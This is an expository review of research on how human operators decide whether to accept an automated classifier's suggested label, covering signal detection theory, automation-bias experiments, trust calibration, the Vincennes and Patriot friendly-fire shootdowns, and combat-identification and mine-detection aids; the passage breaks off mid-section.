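# How people decide whether to accept or reject a machine's suggested classification

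## The decision to accept or reject a suggested label, and how it is measured

An automated classifier sorts cases into classes, labeling a radar contact hostile or friendly, for example, or a heartbeat normal or abnormal. In many workplaces the classifier only suggests a label, and a person decides whether to accept or reject it. Researchers usually call that person the operator and the classifier the aid. The operator often has other evidence about the case, such as a sound, a gauge or a radar track, and each piece of evidence is called a cue. The decision gets hard when the cues point to one class and the aid suggests another.

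Most of the research comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and more recently from computer science. Researchers study how operators should make this decision and how they actually make it. An underlying question, which is easy to miss in the data, is whether operators tell right labels from wrong ones or just accept more labels in some conditions than in others.

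### Four outcomes

A label is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it, so every case ends in one of four ways.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Label is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Label is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Rejecting a wrong label guarantees the right answer only when there are two classes. With more than two, an operator can correctly reject "fishing boat" and still choose the wrong type of ship.

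The aid's reliability is the share of its labels that are correct in the current conditions. Trust is the operator's attitude towards the aid, which experimenters usually measure with a rating. Reliance is how often, and in which cases, the operator accepts the aid's label. Trust and reliance can easily differ. An operator may accept labels from an aid they distrust because they have no time to check, or overrule an aid they trust because a gauge clearly contradicts it.

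Trust is calibrated when it matches the aid's reliability, but the acceptance rate of an operator with calibrated trust need not match it. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time on a two-class task and the operator has no other evidence. An operator with perfectly calibrated trust thinks each label has a 90% chance of being right, so they should accept every label, and they will score 90%. An operator who accepts a random 90% of the labels to match the aid's reliability will score 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

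### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and hearing, separates two quantities that a simple score combines, sensitivity and the criterion. Suppose a lookout must pick out warships among merchant ships. Each ship gives the lookout some amount of evidence that it is a warship. Warships give more on average, but the two groups overlap, so the lookout has to choose a cut-off and answer "warship" for anything above it. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups lie on this evidence, that is, how well the lookout can tell them apart. The criterion is where the lookout puts the cut-off.

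Suppose the warships and merchant ships form two bell curves whose centres lie two standard deviations apart. With the cut-off midway, the lookout catches 84% of warships and wrongly flags 16% of merchant ships. A stricter cut-off might give 69% and 7%, and a laxer one 93% and 31%. The lookout's eyesight is the same in all three cases. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here d′ is about 2 at each cut-off.

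The same idea applies to the labels themselves. If a wrong label is the thing to detect, a hit is the rejection of a wrong label and a false alarm is the rejection of a right one. A warning that makes operators suspicious of an aid will lead them to reject more wrong labels. If they also reject correspondingly more right labels, they have shifted their criterion without getting better at telling wrong labels from right ones.

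### When operator and aid disagree

Take two classes again. Working alone, the operator is right on a share *p* of cases (the unassisted baseline), and the aid is right on a share *a*. Assume that their errors are independent, which fails if, for instance, both work from the same blurred image. They disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. The aid is right and the operator wrong in *a*(1 − *p*) of cases, and the reverse happens in *p*(1 − *a*). So in a disagreement the chance that the aid is right is

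*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)]

If the operator is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, then in 100 cases the aid alone is right in 18 and the operator alone in 8, so the aid is right in 18 of 26 disagreements, or 69%. If the aid's reliability drops to 60%, the aid alone is right in 12 cases and the operator alone in 32, so the aid is right in 27% of disagreements.

If the operator knows only these averages, the rule is to always side with whichever is more reliable, the operator or the aid. With the 90% accurate aid, an operator who follows this rule reproduces the aid's answers and contributes nothing. When both choose the same label, it is right 97% of the time, so agreement justifies more confidence in the label, but it never changes the answer.

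The operator can improve on the aid's accuracy when cases differ in difficulty. Suppose the operator's 80% accuracy is an average of 98% on the easy half of cases and 62% on the hard half, while the aid is 90% accurate on both. When the two disagree, the aid is right only 16% of the time on easy cases but 85% of the time on hard ones. An operator who keeps their own answer on easy cases and takes the aid's label on hard ones is 94% accurate, better than either alone. Taking the aid's label becomes the better choice when the operator's confidence in the particular case falls below the aid's reliability on cases of that kind.

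All of this depends on the operator knowing which half a case belongs to. An operator who feels 98% sure needs to be right about 98% of the time, and one who feels that sure about the hard cases will reject correct labels.

### Rare targets

The 69% is an average over both kinds of disagreement, and such an average can be very misleading when one class is rare. If an aid flags 90% of targets and correctly passes 90% of non-targets, its alarms can still be mostly wrong. (Engineers and physicians call these figures sensitivity and specificity, a narrower use of "sensitivity" than the one above.) When one case in 100 is a target, 10,000 cases include 100 targets, of which the aid flags 90, and 9,900 non-targets, of which it flags 990. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, about 8%, are right, but when the aid raises no alarm, it is right 99.9% of the time.

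The operator is right 80% of the time on either class. When the operator and the "90% reliable" aid disagree, the chance that the aid is right depends on which of them reports a target. If the aid raises an alarm and the operator sees no target, the aid is right about 2% of the time. If the operator sees a target and the aid raises no alarm, the aid is right more than 99% of the time. Even when both report a target, there is one only 27% of the time.

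About eleven of every twelve alarms from such an aid are false, so an operator who dismisses most of them may be reasoning well. Whether the operator should dismiss them also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Acting on every alarm makes sense if missing a target is more than eleven times as bad as responding to a false alarm.

### Where "automation bias" came from

"Automation bias", the best-known term in this literature, came from research on cockpit automation. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists working with NASA's Ames Research Center, began a series of experiments on how people use automated monitoring systems. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues applied the term to errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished errors of commission, where a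 person follows a wrong directive, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid gave no warning. Both are over-reliance, since in an omission error the person accepts the implicit label "normal" when no alarm sounds.

The meaning of "automation bias" has since broadened. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. That definition would include an operator who checked everything carefully and still got it wrong, whereas the original described people who used the aid instead of checking.

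Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes one of the trials, in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays close to those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, then had the alerting system report a fire that did not exist. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

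The main evidence comparing people with and without an aid comes from students. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes 80 undergraduates who each flew eight short simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

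The gauges were perfectly accurate, so students could settle any disagreement with the aid by reading them. Yet students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without an aid. Students with the aid also complied with an average of 3.92 of the six false directives (65%). Nearly a quarter of them complied all six times, and one never complied. The 65% has no baseline because students without an aid received no directives, so the difference in missed events is stronger evidence that the aid itself changed behaviour.

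Students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid was correct, they responded correctly 83 times, against 72. Skitka remarks that they performed almost exactly at the aid's own level, which was 88%. However, they didn't always follow it. They responded correctly on between five and six of its twelve failures and incorrectly on about five of its 88 correct prompts. They showed some ability to tell when the aid was wrong, but very little given that they had infallible gauges in front of them.

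The students over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in its directives, but they put both figures at about 82%. Students who thought it gave false directives more often tended to make fewer errors of both kinds. One passage of the report states the reverse, but the correlations are clear. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints.

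In a follow-up with 144 students, experimenters tried several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" attached to every directive, and some were told they must check each directive. None of this made a detectable difference. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors by name complied with fewer of the six false directives (2.59 on average, against 3.84 under the ordinary instructions), but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

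### Did they fail to look, or look and discount?

People might follow a false directive because they never check the gauge, or because they check it and give it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities by removing the need to check. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke on an aircraft. The flight computer showed engine 1 on fire, but the gauges showed engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. The students had to choose which engine to shut down. Each student answered 18 times, with the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges each set at 90%, 80% or 50%, and the nearest airport either close by or far away. Parts of the report give the highest reliability as 99% instead of 90%.

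On a scale from +1 (always follow the computer) to −1 (always follow the gauges), the average was 0.01. Most students chose whichever source had the higher stated reliability, as the disagreement rule prescribes. The distance to the airport made no difference. When the two sources were equally reliable, students favored neither overall. Individual scores, however, clustered in two groups, one leaning mildly to the computer and the other to the gauges.

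Two more scenarios changed the stakes. In one, 69 students imagined driving home while the car's computer and its gauges gave conflicting signs about whether the engine was overheating. In the other, 61 students had to decide whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. Students again showed no overall preference for the computer. They preferred to act, and tended to stop the car or shut down the reactor whichever source supported doing so, sometimes when it was the less reliable one. This tendency was stronger when stopping the car was safe, and when leaving an overheated reactor running could release radiation.

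Skitka calls this an action bias and regards it as less rational than following the more reliable source. That seems too harsh, because acting against the more reliable source can be right when one error is much worse than the other. Suppose the computer is 80% reliable and indicates overheating, the gauges are 90% reliable and indicate nothing wrong, and the two states were equally likely beforehand. The chance that the reactor is overheating is then 31%. Shutting it down is the better choice if a radiation release is more than about 2.25 times as bad as a needless power cut, and most people would put the ratio far higher. Overheating is rare in real reactors, which would lower the 31%, but the students had no figure for how rare it is.

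Skitka concludes that people commit these errors because they fail to check, since the bias disappeared when both readings were on the page. The inference is reasonable but indirect. The scenarios show that students can weigh two sources sensibly when someone prints each source's reliability beside it and confirms that the students understand the conflict. They don't show whether a busy person sometimes looks at a contradicting gauge without taking it in.

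### Lee and See on calibrated trust

The students who under-rated the aid but followed it anyway are hard to explain if trust alone produces reliance. *Trust in automation*, published in 2004 by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, gives the account of trust that most later work starts from. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In this account, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the aid, and that intention shapes behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in their own ability also play a part.

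People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See, following earlier work by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, call the first error misuse and the second disuse.

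They divide the fit between trust and the aid into calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and what the aid can do. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. It is poor if, for example, an aid's reliability falls from 95% to 60% and the operator's trust barely changes. Specificity can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of the aid rather than to the whole aid. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes from moment to moment rather than only the long-run average.

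Specificity, which ties trust more closely to the single case, is more useful for the accept-or-reject decision than the advice to "calibrate your trust" that people often take from Lee and See. An operator can know a classifier's average accuracy exactly and still not know which labels are wrong. Specificity requires a different sort of knowledge. Lee and See distinguish information about an aid's performance (how it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). An overall track record gives only an average. Knowing something about how a classifier works, or having its track record broken down by noise, helps an operator predict that it will fail on a noisy recording.

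A trusting disposition may not make people worse at noticing a machine's errors. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, only as a question to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

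### What agreement with an aid can show

Experimenters can observe which labels an operator accepts or rejects, but not discrimination itself. The easiest thing to count is how often the operator agrees with the aid. Benk and Sokol (2026) point out in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance in theory but measure both in largely the same way, often by counting how many times people follow the aid. A typical experiment varies the aid's quality and observes whether acceptance rises or falls.

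Such a count does not distinguish the operator in the easy-and-hard example, who keeps their own answer on easy cases, from one who accepts labels at the same rate but chooses at random which ones to reject.

| | Keeps own answer on easy cases | Rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Labels accepted | 94% | 94% |
| Final answers right | 94% | 85% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 49% | 6% |
| Right labels rejected | 1% | 6% |

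Two operators who respond differently to an aid's suggestions can have the same rate of agreement with it. Agreement also includes cases in which the aid had no influence because the operator would have given the same answer anyway.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind, so the review does not show how common those studies are. Eight of the 22 still reported agreement alongside better measures. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. This imbalance matters because frightening people into rejecting every label would reduce over-reliance to zero, even though they would also reject the correct labels.

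Ten of the studies used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance, two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Both require the operator to answer once before seeing the label and again afterwards. Relative AI reliance is how often operators switched when they were wrong at first and the aid was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they were right at first and the aid was wrong. Neither measure is safe to report alone. In the example above, the two operators score nearly the same on relative AI reliance, at 95% and 94%, but 61% and 6% on relative self-reliance.

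Asking operators to commit to an answer before they see the label, which these measures require, is itself an intervention. It is known as cognitive forcing, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the few interventions that seem to improve reliance. Twenty of the 22 experiments used some form of this two-step procedure, so their results may overstate how well operators rely on labels in ordinary work, where they see the label straight away. Twenty of the 22 also tested lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their experience.

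Benk and Sokol raise the more basic objection that trust can be called calibrated only if somebody knows which labels were right and the choice was really between accepting and rejecting. They think that many real decisions meet neither condition, and that experiments often simplify those decisions until they meet both. For example, a hiker who follows a correct recommendation for the shorter path may still get hurt in a storm, when waiting or turning back would have been better. The objection is weaker for a ship that someone will eventually identify. Even then, an operator can often wait and collect another cue, and a study that records only acceptances and rejections does not capture that choice.

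## Air-defence crews: the Vincennes shootdown of 1988 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In each case the crew had very little time to identify what was approaching, but only the Patriot batteries had an aid that suggested a classification.

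### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and ships by radar and displays their position, speed and other data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. Its report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reconstructs events from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

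Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with airlines, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away, and Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes later. He had known of the aircraft for less than four of those minutes and was mostly watching the boats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, books and equipment fell to the floor.

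The crew had reason to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, its jets had flown during a sea battle in April, and intelligence reports had warned of an assault over the 4 July weekend. A year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate *Stark*, and commanders had since received new rules stressing that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. In signal detection terms, the Navy had moved to a laxer criterion for firing.

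| Cue | What the inquiry established | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 13,000 feet at launch | Reported a descent in the last minute |
| Identification signal | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Also reported Mode II, code 1100, which they linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Flight schedule | Flight 655 left 27 minutes late | One sailor checked the schedule and still reported an F-14 |
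| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3 to 4 miles off its centre | Thought airliners kept to the centreline |
| Radar emissions | None detected | Knew that an F-14 could fly with its radar off |
| Radio warnings | No reply; the pilot was probably not listening | Took the silence as a sign of hostility |

Aircraft identify themselves with a transponder that answers coded radio queries, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Only military aircraft use Mode II, but both civil and military aircraft use Mode III, so the airliner's real signal, which was Mode III, could not rule out a fighter. The Mode II reply appeared briefly on a separate IFF display, which showed replies from a range that the identification supervisor set by hand. The supervisor left the range set on the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Fogarty attributes the reply to a military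 aircraft on the ground, whose signal reached the ship because of unusual atmospheric conditions. Aegis stored only the Mode III code for the airliner's track.

The false report of a descent is harder to explain. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the petty officer who relayed track data began calling out that it was losing height, though the petty officer's own console should have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Fogarty also allowed for two simpler explanations. The petty officer may have called out the falling range, which listeners took for altitude, or may have mixed up the two numbers. Rogers's adviser on air threats passed the report on. He could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because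 I reacted to people". He said he knew those people to be reliable.

The crew did consider that the aircraft might be an airliner. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. But the crew's recent experience suggested a military aircraft. In the previous month, US ships in the region had challenged 150 contacts by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Ships mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so those figures are weak evidence of what usually flew out of Bandar Abbas. Ten airline flights were due to leave there that day.

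### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Early press coverage may have encouraged the common story that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew overrode it. The first official account repeated the crew's beliefs as fact. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts Admiral William Crowe's announcement that the plane was diving outside its air corridor with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing inside it. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* then reported that sailors had misread the radar data, which is broadly right but could easily lead readers to assume that Aegis had identified the plane as an airliner.

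Aegis recorded the right altitude and IFF code, but it never produced the label "airliner". Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. People supplied both labels that mattered. One sailor entered the track as "unknown-assumed enemy", and another later tagged it "F-14" on the large screen the senior officers shared. That screen could show the tag but not the altitude, so an officer looking at it would have seen the crew's mistake presented as system data, without the reading that best contradicted it.

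Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data. The *Vincennes* can be roughly compared with the frigate *Sides*, which was 18 miles away. Two of the frigate's crew thought the track was a pilgrimage flight, and its captain judged it no threat. However, the aircraft was not heading for the *Sides*, so the frigate's captain risked less if he was wrong.

The senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about which error mattered. Crowe argued that the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile" without the F-14 tag, and that the reported descent was probably not decisive. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, thought the descent report might have been pivotal. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off, partly because the ship detected no radar emissions from the supposed F-14, so the F-14 label alone was not enough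 for him. By the time he fired, though, the aircraft was at half that distance and apparently diving, so his behaviour cannot show whether the shorter distance or the apparent dive changed his mind.

### How Patriot labelled a Tornado a missile

Patriot classifies targets and shows its conclusions to the crew as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

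On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), attributed the classification to the aircraft's flight profile and its failure to answer IFF queries. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The crew saw a missile symbol coming straight at them with no IFF reply, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

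Patriot had already used the missing reply in choosing the label, so a crew that treats it as separate confirmation counts the same evidence twice. It was also poor evidence. A missing reply suggests an enemy only if friendly aircraft reliably answer and the crew's own equipment works. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the main military form of IFF had performed very badly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. In December 2024 sailors on the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that they did not know their ship's IFF system was faulty.

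The Patriot crew had few cues besides the machine's label. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had hit a real Iraqi missile the day before. Waiting was probably the best option, since the British board thought Patriot would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the label had been right.

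### An order that left no room for a veto

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to add a second check by keeping Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby so that they could not fire. On 2 April, interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the subordinate batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's account, the interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

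Other accounts of this shootdown are simpler. According to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, US Central Command concluded that the crews had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. If Hawley is right, however, Patriot never labelled the F/A-18, and the tactical director had not yet accepted Patriot's label for the false track.

In an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) blames the crews' failure to question their labels on decisions that others had made years before. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but operators' training never covered this. Crews learned to react quickly and to trust "the system without question". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic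 missiles had also weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft.

Hawley calls the result automation bias. The term fits the training better than the actions of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Skitka's students had accurate gauges and failed to use them. The Patriot crew made the obvious check, but it gave the wrong result because a transponder was broken. They relied too much on the label, but there is little sign that they ignored a cue that contradicted it.

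### The missing cases

US Patriot batteries engaged eleven targets in the war, nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board compares these two mistakes with about 41,000 coalition flights, which gives one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,500 flights. The two rates differ so much because enemy missiles were rare compared with coalition flights.

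Neither figure measures how well the crews could tell right labels from wrong ones. If launches in automatic mode count as acceptances, nine engagements were correct acceptances and two were cases of over-reliance. There was apparently no under-reliance, since the batteries engaged every missile that threatened an area they were defending. The Board's public summary does not give the number of times crews held fire when Patriot wrongly labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile. The crews caught none of the wrong labels if there were only two, but 99% of them if there were 200. Laboratory tests of identification aids can count all four outcomes, but accident inquiries begin with the wrong acceptances.

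The *Vincennes* case has the same problem. Many other encounters in the Gulf involved tense crews, unanswered warnings and ambiguous aircraft but ended without a shot, and nobody reconstructed those second by second. The shootdown shows that an IFF display could attach one aircraft's signal to another's track, but not how often expecting an attack misleads crews or how often it helps them.

Hindsight affects both witnesses' memories and later judgments of what a crew should have done. A supervisor on the *Vincennes* remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and a range of six miles. The tapes show that it reached that height 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell into the sea. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, saying there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley regards that as hindsight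 bias, since the evidence was much easier to interpret once everyone knew what the missile had hit.

### How officers match cues to a pattern

The losses on the *Stark* and Flight 655 led the Navy to set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* (Ozkan, Rowe and colleagues, 2005) summarises its findings. Crews mixed up data from different aircraft, kept their first threat assessment through a whole scenario regardless of new information, and forgot or confused track numbers. Something like this last error happened on the *Vincennes*. Flight 655 was briefly track 4474 before it became 4131, and a few minutes later a sailor called up 4474 and got a different aircraft 110 miles away. Nothing in the inquiry shows that this affected the decision to fire.

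TADMUS researchers built a prototype display that listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft. Experienced officers found its method of ranking threats too simple, which prompted new studies of how officers rank them. Liebhaber and Feher report in *Air Threat Assessment* that the participants, who averaged three and a half years of air-defence work at sea, drew on 18 cues but typically used between 6 and 13 for any one aircraft. The six most important were, in order, the aircraft's origin, its IFF mode, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from an airway, and its radar emissions.

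An officer first guesses the kind of aircraft, such as an airliner. Each kind has what Liebhaber and Feher call a template, which lists the cues to check, the values to expect and a starting threat rating. The officer then checks the cues in a fairly fixed order, the most important first. In their model, the officer stops after six cues if all are as expected, and otherwise keeps checking until the aircraft fits the template again or the cues run out. Each value also changes the threat rating. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and 500 knots adds 1.8.

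Liebhaber and Feher compared the model's threat ratings with those of 17 experienced officers and found a correlation of 0.71. The model therefore accounts for about half the variation in the officers' ratings, and the reported significance level implies only about ten data points. Both the model and the officers rated enemy aircraft as more threatening than friendly ones. But the correlation measures how well the model imitates officers, so copying their mistakes would raise it.

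When a cue did not fit, officers showed no sign of switching to another template. In about 36% of such cases they explained the cue away by attributing it to some other cause or to a plausible intention. A single conflicting value on one of the six main cues was often enough to make them change the aircraft's threat rating, but they did so without reconsidering what the aircraft was.

Crowe's defence of Rogers contains several explanations of this kind. An attacker might send a Mode III signal as camouflage or fly in an airway to confuse its target, but an airliner is more likely to do either. Suppose a fighter is half as likely as an airliner to send only Mode III, half as likely to fly in an airway, and half as likely to climb steadily as it approaches. If the three cues are independent, together they cut the odds that the aircraft is a fighter to an eighth of what they were, even though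 each cue could be explained if it were a fighter.

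## Friend-or-foe and mine-detection aids: what telling operators the error rate does

Infantry soldiers also have to tell friends from enemies in seconds, and engineers have designed identification aids for them. In two such systems, a soldier aims a microwave or laser signal at a figure, and a friend's equipment sends a signal back. As with the IFF on the Tornado, a friend with a broken transponder looks like an enemy. One remedy is to tell soldiers how often the aid is wrong, so that they can rely on it the right amount. In experiments with several kinds of aid, telling people the error rate often changed how readily they accepted labels, but there is much less evidence that it helped them tell right labels from wrong ones.

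### Camouflaged soldiers

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), Dzindolet and colleagues showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. About half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier, and each slide appeared for about three-quarters of a second. Students with an aid then saw either the word "present" and a red circle or the word "absent" and a green one. The aid was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time, depending on the group, and the experimenters told students their aid's accuracy early on. Students could take as long as they liked to answer.

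The probability of error was .27 when the aid was wrong (over-reliance) and .13 when it was right (under-reliance). The two figures come from different sets of slides, so they cannot be added together or read as shares of all errors. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, calculated each figure from the curve that plots hits against false alarms as the criterion moves, rather than by counting errors. The .27 is roughly the chance that a student shown one slide with a soldier and one without would pick the wrong slide when the aid was wrong about both.

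At all three levels of reliability, students erred more often when the aid was wrong (over-reliance) than when it was right (under-reliance). This gap alone does not show that they gave the aid too much weight, because anyone who gives it any weight will make more errors when it is wrong. For example, if students would have been wrong on 20% of the slides without the aid, then a wrong label raised their error rate by seven points and a right label lowered it by seven.

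If the same figures are treated as ordinary error rates, they suggest that students with the best aid followed it too little. Over 100 slides, a 90% reliable aid would be wrong on 10. Students using it would make about 15 errors, 3 when the aid was wrong and 12 when it was right, so they would do better to accept every label. With the 60% aid, they would make about 19 errors, 11 when it was wrong and 8 when it was right, far fewer than the aid's own 40. Students should have relied on the 90% aid much more than on the 60% one, but Dzindolet and colleagues found no sign that they did. The researchers suggest that feedback after every slide might have worked better than a figure given once.

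In a separate set of experiments, students answered before they saw the aid's label. Afterwards they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten random slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among students who had just learned that the aid did far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. Nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment explained that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

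Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing, since an aid's label cannot bias an answer a student has already given. But the decisions also differed. Students who saw the label first could follow the aid on some slides and not others, while the coupon choice was all or nothing. Students needed only the averages to make the coupon choice, yet most who saw them still chose the less accurate source.

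### An aid mounted on a rifle

*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) describes a test of a simulated aid much closer to the real ones, with an interrogator on the soldier's rifle and a transponder on the target's helmet. The aid identified a friend if the transponder replied and showed "unknown" if it didn't. The 24 participants worked without the aid and with it at different levels of reliability, and the experimenters told half of them the level.

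The researchers measured reliance by the shift in each participant's criterion, which is how much visual evidence they needed before shooting. Someone who takes "unknown" as a sign of an enemy will need less evidence than they did without the aid. The more weight they give the aid, the larger the shift. This measures reliance better than counting agreements with the aid, but it does not show whether participants shot the right people.

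The more reliable the aid, the more operators should shift their criterion. Participants who knew the reliability adjusted their criterion to it more appropriately than participants who had to work it out for themselves. Participants who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but belief and reliance were not correlated. The study had only 24 participants, so this is weak evidence that belief and reliance are unrelated.

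These aids can also improve discrimination, because a transponder's reply gives soldiers information they cannot get by looking. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry Friendly Fire Engagements* tested a system on an M16A2 rifle at 100% and 60% reliability. Reliability affected how many friendly targets participants engaged, especially in combination with visibility, but had no detectable effect on how many threats they missed. If the aid had only made participants more reluctant to shoot, they should have missed more threats as well.

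### The same reliability with different errors

Naval mine hunters look for mines in sonar images of the seabed, which are full of rocks and other objects of similar size. Designers usually set detection software to flag anything suspicious, because missing a mine is so dangerous. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested what happens when such an aid is set to make more false alarms and correspondingly fewer misses. Seventy participants, mostly students, searched images into which the experimenters had inserted realistic mines. The aid drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine, and it was right on 83% of images at both settings.

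| | Low false-alarm setting | High false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses, in 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Marked images that contained a mine | 87% | 79% |
| Unmarked images that contained no mine | 80% | 88% |

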